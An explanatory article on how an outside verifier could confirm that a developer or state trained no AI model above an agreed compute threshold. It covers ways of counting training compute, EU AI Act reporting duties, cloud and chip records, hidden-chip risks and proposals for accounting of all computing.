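# Proof of non-training: showing that a developer has trained no AI system above an agreed compute threshold

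## What the claim says and what would establish it

To train a large artificial intelligence (AI) model, developers run software that processes an enormous amount of text or other data and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until its predictions are good. Using the finished model, for example to answer a question, is called inference. Training and inference run on the same specialised processors, called AI chips or accelerators. Nvidia's H100 is a common one, and researchers often state computing capacity in H100-equivalents.

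A training run is usually measured by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it used, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre). The provider must then notify the Commission and take on further duties, but it may continue training. Some proposed international agreements would ban training above a set threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set such a threshold, at values between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

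Proof of non-training is evidence that lets an outsider conclude that a developer or state has carried out no training run above an agreed compute threshold. Agreements need it because a state gives something up by staying within the threshold, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states may be unwilling to do so if they cannot trust their rivals to do the same. Since each side promises not to carry out larger runs, checking compliance means checking that none took place.

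"Proof of non-training" is not an established term. The closest statement of the idea is in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes monitoring chips to check compliance with rules on large training runs. The scheme involves proving that a forbidden run did not take place, partly by proving which runs did. If the chips were busy with known, permitted work for the whole period, they could not also have been used for a forbidden run.

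In proof-of-learning, an older line of research, a developer shows that it did the computation behind a given model, for instance to settle who owns it. This establishes a minimum amount of computation by the developer, whereas proof of non-training must establish a maximum that covers all of the developer's work. When *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) surveyed the field, developers had no working mechanism even for proof-of-learning.

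### The exact claim

Baker and colleagues take the terms "Prover" and "Verifier" from computer security. The Prover is the party that claims to comply, and the Verifier is the party that must be convinced. The Prover claims that between one date and another, nobody under its control carried out a training run of more than H FLOP on chips of the listed kinds. Each part of this claim must be specified before anyone can check it.

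"Nobody under its control" covers far more people for a state than for a company. Article IV of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would prohibit each party from training above the threshold or permitting anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. A government that has trained nothing itself could therefore still make a false claim if a firm on its territory trained a system above the threshold without telling it. For a company, the phrase must include subsidiaries and any computing capacity it rents from cloud providers.

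The claim needs dates because any stock of chips will pass any compute threshold if it runs for long enough. On Shavit's figures, which assume full speed throughout, ten H100s could repeat the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in a year. Without dates, the claim cannot be compared with how much computing the Prover's chips could have done.

H is a single number, but people can dispute which computation counts toward it. Shavit covers only the accelerators that data centres use, not consumer graphics cards, and so do Koopmanschap and Barten. Shavit also notes that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already on the market by 2023, that many lacked the security features the scheme requires, and that governments might be unable to locate some of them. Because of these chips, the scheme could not reliably catch runs below a certain size. So a Verifier who accepts the claim is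 also judging that nobody could have done a run of size H on the chips left off the list.

### Two ways to count

The first method works from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is approximate. For each token (a word or piece of a word), each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations while the software works out how to correct it. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Trinity Large as having 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion training tokens. The active count gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, while using all 400 billion would give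 about 4 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

The second method works from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful work. It is always well below 100% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published most of the numbers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens of training text. Six times their product is 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the paper gives 3.8 × 10²⁵.

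The team measured about 400 trillion useful FLOP per second (4 × 10¹⁴) on each of 16,384 H100s. NVIDIA gives the chip's peak as 989 trillion at the 16-bit precision that Meta used, so utilisation was a little over 40%. Together the chips did about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or 5.7 × 10²³ per day, so 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 67 days. That duration is calculated, and it assumes that the run never stopped and kept the same configuration throughout. In fact, the team used 8,192 chips for part of the work and had frequent interruptions.

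The two methods draw on different evidence, since parameters and tokens come from the developer's own files, while chips, power and time leave traces that outsiders can examine. Erben and colleagues therefore list checking that the two counts agree as one way to verify a declared figure. For a claim of non-training, the hardware count is more useful because it gives a Verifier an upper limit on the computation the chips could have done, even when their work is entirely unknown.

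### Why a finished model is not enough

If a Verifier fully confirms the Llama figures, that establishes facts about only one model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the cluster (a group of chips wired together to work as one machine) held about 24,000 H100s, and training the 405B model used at most 16,000 of them. The other 8,000 or so, at the same speed over the same 67 days, could have done about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nothing suggests that Meta used them for a second large run, but studying the 405B model could not rule it out, because a model's weights (its parameters) contain no record of what the cluster's other chips were doing.

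Examining everything a developer has released does not help much either. Baker and colleagues note that this would miss violations that never become public, and a developer with a forbidden model has a reason not to release it.

A model's weights are poor evidence even of how that model was trained. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) points out that two training runs with the same code and data can produce different weights, so an auditor cannot simply repeat the run and compare. It adds that developers have incentives to under-report how much training went into a model. Researchers are working on better certificates for single runs, which would fix this. The certificate that Liu and Sharma (2026) describe in *Training Witnesses* can even support the claim that a given piece of data played no part in a run, but it has no bearing on whether the developer carried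 out another run.

### Three conditions, all necessary

A Verifier therefore has to start from the chips and ask what all of them did. Baker and colleagues divide the problem according to what the Prover has declared, meaning reported to the Verifier, preferably through technology that keeps the contents confidential. Their framework covers many possible rules on AI, and they note that completing all of it would support claims about what development did *not* take place. Applied to a compute threshold, it comes to this:

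- The declared runs are what the Prover says they are (subgoal 1.A), and each of them is below the threshold (subgoal 1.B).
- The known chips have no unreported use (subgoal 2.A).
- No unknown chips exist in quantities that matter (subgoal 2.B).

Under a compute threshold, subgoal 1.B mostly requires comparing two numbers, once subgoal 1.A has made the first one trustworthy. Under other rules it can be very demanding, and may require testing a model for dangerous capabilities. If everything on the list is true, it follows logically that no forbidden run took place on the chips in question.

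A hypothetical Prover declares 10,000 H100s for a 90-day period with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At the speed Meta reached, these chips can do 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, so a forbidden run needs about a third of their capacity. The Prover may have no other chips and account for every hour of each one, but its claim is false if training that used a third of the capacity was recorded as inference. The claim could also be false if every entry is accurate but the entries add up to only 65% of what the chips could have done, because the missing 35% is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a forbidden run. Even if the accounts are accurate and complete for all 10,000 chips, the Prover could do the run on another 3,300 in a building the Verifier doesn't know about.

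The claim might still be true if the accounts have a gap, because the chips may have stood idle or somebody may have lost the logs. But the gap leaves the Prover without a proof, and an honest Prover with bad records is in much the same position as a dishonest one. The Prover therefore also needs evidence of when the chips were idle.

Good work on one condition therefore cannot make up for neglect of another. Baker and colleagues reason that a rational violator will choose the route with the lowest risk of detection, so the arrangement is roughly as strong as its weakest part. If a Verifier would notice a false declaration or unreported use of known chips nine times in ten, but hidden chips only three times in ten, the chance of detecting such a violator is three in ten. They acknowledge that a Prover could also combine violations that are each too small to matter. For example, 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP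 under a false description, 3 × 10²⁴ in unreported hours and 4 × 10²⁴ on unknown chips add up to 1.1 × 10²⁵. They propose leaving a margin, for instance by checking each condition against half the real threshold. With three routes open, half would not quite be enough, and a cautious Verifier would check each condition against a third of the threshold.

Other authors divide the problem differently but arrive at similar parts. Koopmanschap and Barten treat everything that happens on monitored chips as a single problem, and they separate unknown chips into newly made ones that might escape monitoring and existing ones already hidden. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as thresholds fall.

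Many technical proposals do not address hidden chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, adopts the same subgoals and works on 1.A and 2.A, but leaves hidden chips out of scope. That is reasonable for a research paper, but a Verifier with only this system would have no proof of non-training, however well it worked.

### Provers with too few chips

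A Prover that cannot access enough chips to do a forbidden run within the period needs only an inventory of the chips it can access. The first two conditions do not apply, because it does not matter what those chips were doing.

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, one H100 does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore takes about 289,000 H100-days, or some 3,200 H100s for 90 days, far more than the 200 a university department might have. The table repeats this calculation for the range of proposed thresholds. It also shows how many chips would be enough if they ran at their theoretical peak, which NVIDIA puts at 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 trillion in less precise 8-bit arithmetic.

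| Threshold (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days, at the speed Meta reached | At the 16-bit peak | At the 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 130 | 65 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 1,300 | 650 |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 130,000 | 65,000 |

The column for realistic speed is best for estimating what a known run required. It is too lenient for ruling a run out, because a Prover that used its chips more efficiently than Meta did could manage with fewer. Shavit makes the conservative assumption that training uses every operation a chip can perform. Nobody gets close to that in practice (the Llama team reached 38 to 43% after careful tuning), so the last two columns are probably far too strict. Still, a Prover with 3,000 H100s should not expect a chip count to show that it stayed below 10²⁵.

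The answer also depends on the length of the period. At Meta's speed per GPU, about 790 H100s running for a full year are enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

The inventory must also be complete, including rented and borrowed chips, and the Verifier needs some reason to believe that there are no others. This repeats the third condition in full. It may be quite manageable for a small company, since purchases and cloud contracts leave invoices. This approach does not help the large developers, or the states that host them, whose claims matter most.

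Low thresholds are also harder to verify. Baker and colleagues design their framework for thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and warn that smaller uses would require more intrusive and more precise methods. A threshold of 10²⁵ is roughly at the lower edge of that scale. At 10²⁴, the strictest proposed threshold, 320 H100s are enough for a violation, and far more Provers would have too many chips to rely on an inventory.

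### A company's claim and a state's claim

Shavit distinguishes domestic oversight, where a government checks companies within its borders, from international oversight, where governments or international bodies check companies and governments in many countries. The claim can be worded the same way in both settings, but each requires different evidence to make it believable.

A regulator can order a company to keep records and punish it for false ones. The company does not control customs, the power grid or the courts, so the regulator can also look for evidence there. In Europe, the notification duty already creates a weak version of the claim, because a provider that has trained a general-purpose model and does not notify the Commission is in effect claiming that it stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP.

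A rival state has none of these powers on the Prover's territory, and the Prover may control most of the records and institutions that a domestic regulator would rely on. The Prover will also reasonably worry that inspections could be used to steal its models. Shavit adds that a government could make several firms each contribute a small part of their chips to one shared training run. An audit of any single firm would then find little, and the suggested answer is to treat all the firms' chips as one stock. The state's claim is therefore much harder to establish than its companies' claims taken together.

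In both settings, Shavit assumes that the Prover will break the rule only if it can still appear to comply. Under that assumption, open refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of guilt, as it does in a financial audit. If the Prover does not mind getting caught, verification can give warning but little else.

These proposals are still only designs. Shavit, Baker and colleagues, and Koopmanschap and Barten report no case in which an outsider has verified a developer's or state's claim of non-training. The working prototypes deal with the easier, positive task of certifying a single run. Aguirre and Millet tied a model's weights to its training inputs using security modules of a kind already present in most servers, but only for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and with no outside audit at the time. Liu and Sharma tested their certificates on models of 100 million to 2 billion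 parameters, the largest about one two-hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

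## What counts toward the compute total

The meaning of a developer's claim to have stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP depends on which computation it counts. Most published estimates of training compute cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. They leave out test runs and later training, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article that also found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. The EU AI Act has a broader rule, which counts the computation used in all activities meant to improve a model before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model).

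### Counting by model or by project

Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation by default. A developer may leave out a computation only if it does not directly update the final model's parameters and does not create training inputs that depend on the model's state at that moment.

Erben and colleagues illustrate the second test with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing against itself. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations, and its neural network then learned from the result. The search took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move, while learning from that move took about 10¹¹. A rule that covered only parameter updates would miss more than 99% of this compute. They would count the search, because the positions it produced came from that particular network's play and would be much less useful for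 training a different one.

Their study is outside advice, and the European Commission (2025) decided some points differently in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Under the guidelines, a developer should count all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting all the computation a developer spends on creating a model, whether or not the final model strictly needed it. They would exempt open resources that the developer got for free from others, and also work that only reduces risks to society. Developers could use reasonable estimates but would have to justify them in an itemised report. A separate spending threshold would serve as a cross-check, since a developer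 may not know how much computation an outside supplier used but does have the bill. Casper and colleagues offer these as principles for a future standard and take no position on where a threshold should be.

### The disputed items

**Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.** In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the software adjusts it towards the ones that scored well. Erben and colleagues count both the attempts and the adjustments, for the same reason as in the AlphaGo Zero case. Training after pre-training used to add little to the total. They estimate that the first round of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1% of pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length, they cite an estimate that training after pre-training took about 20% of the total. They say they have limited insight into how other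 developers do this training.

Some later training uses so little compute that counting it barely changes the total. Erben and colleagues give the example of Tülu 405B, a model that the research institute AllenAI tuned on pairs of better and worse answers. That tuning took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model, and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

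**Text generated by other models.** Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate this text, because the developer can store the text and use it to train other models. They also argue that the compute per example is hard to define when a developer generates a hundred answers and keeps one, and that a developer who generates its own text should not look worse than one who buys it. But they acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission follows the Act and requires developers to count the compute used to generate text that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples. Publicly accessible text is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell which of it came from a model.

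In **distillation**, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", usually a larger model. If the student learns to imitate the teacher's full predicted probabilities, Erben and colleagues count the computation the teacher uses to produce them, but not the computation that trained the teacher. If the teacher supplies only finished text, their rule for synthetic data applies and none of the teacher's computation counts. They list distillation among the problems they have not solved. The Commission also exempts the teacher's training, but Casper and colleagues would include it. They cite DeepSeek-V3 as a warning because its developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, which left out the teacher.

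This gap is narrower than it looks for proof of non-training, because a Prover that trained a teacher above the threshold during the period has already committed a violation, however the student is counted. The rule for counting the student matters when the teacher predates the agreement, belongs to someone else, or is just below the threshold.

Developers can merge several models into one by combining their parameters. Erben and colleagues would count any shared starting model once and add the separate training that each version received. For a mixture-of-experts model built from existing models, they would count only the largest component, so ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each would count as 10²⁵ FLOP rather than 10²⁶. They concede that this could let a developer hide computation, and suggest that regulators reconsider if that happens. The choice of rule could decide whether a developer violated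 a strict limit. If two versions of an 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP model each receive another 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training and are then combined, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the first rule and 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the mixture-of-experts rule. The Commission's guidelines tell developers to include the computation that trained the combined parameters.

**Further training of somebody else's open model.** Suppose a Prover downloads Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and trains it with another 5 × 10²⁴. Erben and colleagues would count the total, 4.3 × 10²⁵. Casper and colleagues would count only the 5 × 10²⁴, unless the same developer had released the open model shortly before, for example within six months.

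EU law instead handles the case by determining who is responsible for the modified model. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission treats the second developer as the provider if its added training uses more than a third of the original compute, which in this example is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a separate limit for training after pre-training, which Koopmanschap and Barten list as 10²³ FLOP. Such a limit helps a Verifier because the Prover's chips can provide evidence only of the training that ran on them, and the rest ran on another company's chips.

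Erben and colleagues leave abandoned runs out of the total because they regard failed experiments as general research. The Commission likewise exempts experiments that helped the final model only through what people learned from them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving out discarded branches. Casper and colleagues object that this exclusion would let developers omit large parts of their work.

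The exemption cannot stand as written in a non-training agreement. Erben and colleagues define the total in terms of the final deployed model, which suits a law on products. Read literally, their definition would exclude a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the developer never released the result. The same run would clearly violate an agreement that bans the training itself. An agreement that borrowed this definition would have to drop the word "deployed" and count every run, finished or not.

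**Continuous training.** Some developers may move towards updating a model indefinitely, so that no single run has a clear start or end. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a developer should notify the regulator when it commits to a programme that will pass the threshold within a defined time. Under a related European Commission rule, further development by the same provider remains part of the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The model's total can then only grow. For example, a model that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and receives another 5 × 10²³ each month would reach 10²⁵ after eight months. A claim covering only the latest year would count just 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of updates. The parties must therefore agree whether earlier training carries over into each new period.

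### The same project under four rules

The table applies these rules to a hypothetical project with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. All amounts are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold is 10.

| Work done | Final pre-training run only | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
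| Generating private training text with a teacher | – | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Training the teacher | – | – | – | 4 |
| Abandoned runs | – | – | – | 3 |
| **Total** | **6** | **7** | **8.5** | **15.5** |

The developer could honestly claim to be below the threshold under three of the rules, but it is more than 50% above the threshold under the fourth.

Its chips did 15.5 units of work in every case. Proof of non-training requires the Verifier to start from the chips, so the Verifier will see all of this work, and the Prover must then show which part is exempt. Erben and colleagues point out that hardware measurements cannot show what each operation was for, and they advise against excluding specific techniques, although their own rule excludes several. The broad rule proposed by Casper and colleagues fits chip-level evidence better. However, the boundary of a project can be unclear under this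 rule, since the same basic research may serve several models, and they accept that some grey areas will remain.

Their exemption for safety work would also be hard to check. A Verifier would have to judge the purpose of a computation, and Erben and colleagues warn that safety training often improves capabilities too.

Reporting rules also allow errors that would be too large for a strict limit. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so a reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be 1.17 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. They would also combine a hardware count and a model-based count by taking their geometric mean. If those counts were 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁴, the mean would fall just below 10²⁵. Averaging is reasonable when the threshold only triggers a reporting requirement, but a Verifier who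 wants to rule out a violation should use the higher count.

### Does a compute limit also limit capability?

Even with a perfect counting rule, a model trained below the threshold in two years may be as capable as one well above it today, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. If it improves sixfold each year, the model will take about 2.8 × 10²⁴, well below a threshold of 10²⁵.

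Published estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines a 2024 estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years. It finds that gains depend strongly on scale, and that the ten-year gain could be only 20-fold for very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. The table converts these figures to yearly rates and adds the two assumed rates from the example.

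| Basis | Gain per year | Compute in two years for what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today | Years until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold in ten years (very small runs) | 1.35x | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 |
| Doubling every nine months | 2.5x | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 |
| 22,000-fold in ten years | 2.7x | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 |
| Assumed | 3x | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 |
| Assumed | 6x | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 |

The first row is weak evidence about the runs an agreement would cover, which are about a billion times larger. But the same paper's results are a reason to distrust any steady yearly rate. At 2023 levels of compute, 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the Transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If progress comes in a few large steps, the next two years could bring very little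 or far more than the average.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead looks for newer models that match the capabilities of earlier ones with less compute. Its data included too few starting models of very different sizes to test whether these efficiency gains depend on scale. Erben and colleagues add that experiments at the scale of the largest models are prohibitively expensive, so this question may stay open for some time.

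A limit could itself change the rate of efficiency gains. Erben and colleagues expect thresholds to push developers towards methods that need less compute, which would speed up gains below the limit. But if large gains appear only in large runs, banning those runs would slow the gains. The historical figures come from a period without such a ban, so they don't show which effect would be stronger.

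Some improvements need little or no extra training. Erben and colleagues cite a model of 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. They caution that small models still seem less flexible than large ones across different subjects. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing regime it compared attaches duties to training compute and none to inference. A Prover could therefore prove non-training while its systems became considerably more capable.

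A compute limit is still useful. With the methods available at any one time, more training compute tends to produce a more capable model, so a developer below the limit has to wait for the methods to improve. Based on the figures above for large models, it takes roughly one to two and a half years for the training compute needed to fall tenfold.

### Revising the threshold

The usual reply is to revise the threshold on a schedule. Casper and colleagues suggest every three or six months, and Erben and colleagues propose two reviews a year. But Erben and colleagues want the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶, because at 10²⁵ regulators could soon face hundreds of models, many from earlier generations. They want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. A threshold with that purpose should rise with the compute used in the largest training runs, which has doubled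 about every six months according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

It is uncertain how much compute the largest training runs now use. Epoch AI, an outside research organisation that tracks training runs, estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. No estimates have been published for the closed models of 2026. If the compute used in the largest runs kept doubling every six months, it passed 10²⁷ FLOP during 2026, but this is only an extrapolation.

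An agreement meant to hold capability at a fixed level would instead have to lower its threshold over time. To keep pace with threefold yearly gains, a limit of 10²⁵ would have to fall to 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years, and with sixfold gains to 2.8 × 10²³. Each reduction would leave existing models above the new limit. Erben and colleagues note that regulators might then need extra conditions, such as a cut-off date for a model's development. Training runs often take two to six months, so developers would also need advance notice to avoid breaking a limit that changed during a run.

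The greater problem is verification. At Meta's speed, a 90-day run at the limit would need about 360 H100s instead of 3,200 after two years of threefold yearly gains, and about 90 after two years of sixfold yearly gains. A hidden site that small is much harder to find. A violation would also cost less. Erben and colleagues put the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run at roughly $7 million, which two years of threefold gains would cut to less than $800,000.

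## Evidence from a developer's own records

Developers already keep most of the records that a Verifier would ask for first. AI chips cost so much that a large developer has to know how many it has, what ran on them and how efficiently. Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to have careful records of this kind, although few publish them. European Union law requires some of these records.

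### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and must supply information showing that the threshold has been or will be passed. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers notify the Commission once they have committed their chips to pre-training, usually between a few days and two weeks before the run starts. By then a provider should know which clusters it will use for each phase, how efficiently it expects them to run, and the shortest and longest time the run might take. A Verifier could later compare these plans with records of the actual run.

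A provider below the threshold does not have to notify, but must still keep technical documentation unless it releases the model under a free and open-source licence. The documentation must state the computation used for training, the training time, the design of the model and of its training process, and the known or estimated energy consumption. The provider must give this information to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. A company whose largest model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP should therefore have a document stating this figure.

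These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand the documentation, and any further information it needs to assess compliance, under Article 91 of the Act. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model, and it can request access to the source code to do so. It can fine a provider up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect or misleading answers.

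The Commission sends these requests to the provider of a particular model. It can ask how much computation went into that model, but the Act does not require a developer to account for everything its chips did. Even a complete and accurate EU file therefore helps show only that the declared runs are what the developer says they are, which is one of the three conditions for proof of non-training.

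### Checking a declared figure

Hardware-based and parameter-based estimates of compute can differ by up to a factor of two, even when the developer reports honestly, if some of the inputs are guesses. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. If a smaller gap still looks odd, the regulator can request the numbers behind each estimate.

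This tolerance is too generous for a strict limit. If a developer declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the true figure could be twice as high, the run may have used 1.8 × 10²⁵. A Verifier who allows a factor of two can be confident only about runs declared below 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the two methods give similar results when the developer discloses all the inputs, so a Verifier with full access could require much closer agreement.

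A more basic weakness is that both counts come from the developer. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison would not detect fraudulent reporting, because false figures can be consistent with each other. To verify directly, the authority or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware.

Energy use provides another figure to compare. At the speed Meta reached with Llama 3.1, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million H100-hours. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, an assumed figure that includes its share of the server and cooling, the run uses roughly 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A developer that declared half the computation but reported all this energy would have to explain the difference. The data must be detailed enough to isolate the run, which a company's annual total is not. Energy records also cannot distinguish training from other heavy work. (Power sensors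 inside data centres produce much finer data and raise separate questions.)

Regulators can also estimate compute from how well a model performs. Language models make fewer prediction errors as their size, data and training compute increase, and this relationship is regular enough to give a rough compute figure from test results. Erben and colleagues suggest using this method for spot checks on models that providers have declared clearly below the threshold. It requires a model to test but no confidential information. Because better training methods can produce the same high score as more compute, a surprising result is a reason to ask questions rather than evidence of a violation.

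### Records held by cloud providers

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. These companies keep records to bill customers and monitor performance, so the regulator can check a developer's figures against the cloud company's.

Erben and colleagues propose that cloud companies report the type and size of large workloads. The hardware alone is a simple indicator of type, because a customer that rented tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network for a long period was probably training a large model. To estimate size, the regulator can apply the hardware count to the rented chips or use records of data traffic between them. Either method gives only an upper limit on the possible size of a training run.

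That can be enough for proof of non-training. If a customer's bills show 1,000 H100s for 50 days, those chips could have done at most 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at their theoretical 8-bit peak, which rules out a 10²⁵ FLOP training run on them. The Verifier still has to establish that the customer had no other chips.

This evidence is weaker when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as they do at Google. A developer can also divide its work among several providers, none of which would see the whole. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist conclude that cloud companies could probably detect "compute structuring", which means splitting or modifying workloads to avoid regulation. Their conclusion depends on assumptions about what those companies can observe.

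The legal obstacles may be greater than the technical ones. Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its rules abroad or reach agreements with other governments. They suggest that developers could instead voluntarily request records from their cloud companies to show their own compliance. That arrangement suits proof of non-training, where the Prover must convince the Verifier.

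### Runs that nobody declared

All of these checks start from a particular model or a known customer. Erben and colleagues treat undeclared training runs as a separate problem because the developer has given the regulator no figure to check. The regulator must first find out who has enough computing capacity for a large run, then whether any of them has put a model on the EU market without notifying the Commission. A non-training agreement needs a broader second step, because a forbidden model may never reach any market.

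Governments could find these developers by requiring cloud companies to identify their large customers, much as banks must identify theirs to prevent money laundering. The records could include a customer's corporate structure, its real owners and its stated purpose for the chips. In 2023, US Executive Order 14110 directed that American cloud companies identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models on their hardware and report the training to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

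Chip makers have started to collect some related information. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia will require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to install its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool helps identify and locate chips, and covers more than 100,000 of them in data centres. Nvidia also plans to inspect chips in person after delivery, but has not explained how it will enforce the requirement. These measures are meant to stop chips from reaching forbidden destinations, so the tool supports an inventory but does not show what the chips were used for.

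Regulators could also require companies to report large clusters. The same executive order set the reporting level at a peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which corresponds to about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. A cluster just below that level could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about three days at Meta's speed per chip. An agreement with a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would therefore need a reporting level tens of times lower.

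Employees may know about unreported training runs. The AI Act applies existing EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators consider whether AI developers and cloud companies need more specific measures.

### An account of all computing

In November 2026, writers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, proposed that AI companies regularly report how they use all of their compute, rather than accounting for one model at a time (Lifland, 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). Independent auditors would verify the reports, which would state, for example, how much compute went to AI research, safety research and serving customers.

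The auditors would have to verify that the company allocates the computing they can see as it claims, and that it uses no other computing. Lifland argues that almost any restriction short of switching the chips off, including a rule that requires approval before a training run, depends on both checks, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work undetected. He describes his confidence in the arguments as medium.

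Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the accounts in more detail. Each company would keep a database with an entry for every workload, recording the chip type, the time window and the number of GPU-hours (one chip for one hour). The other fields depend on the kind of work:

| Workload | Who ran it | What else the entry records |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets, any jobs or AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
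| Serving customers | The customer's access key or login | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and whether the results feed into training |
| The company's own use of models | The internal access key | The same, plus any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring for misuse or other problems | The job's owner | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and which workloads it monitors |

The company would omit transcripts for customers whose contracts prohibit it from storing their data.

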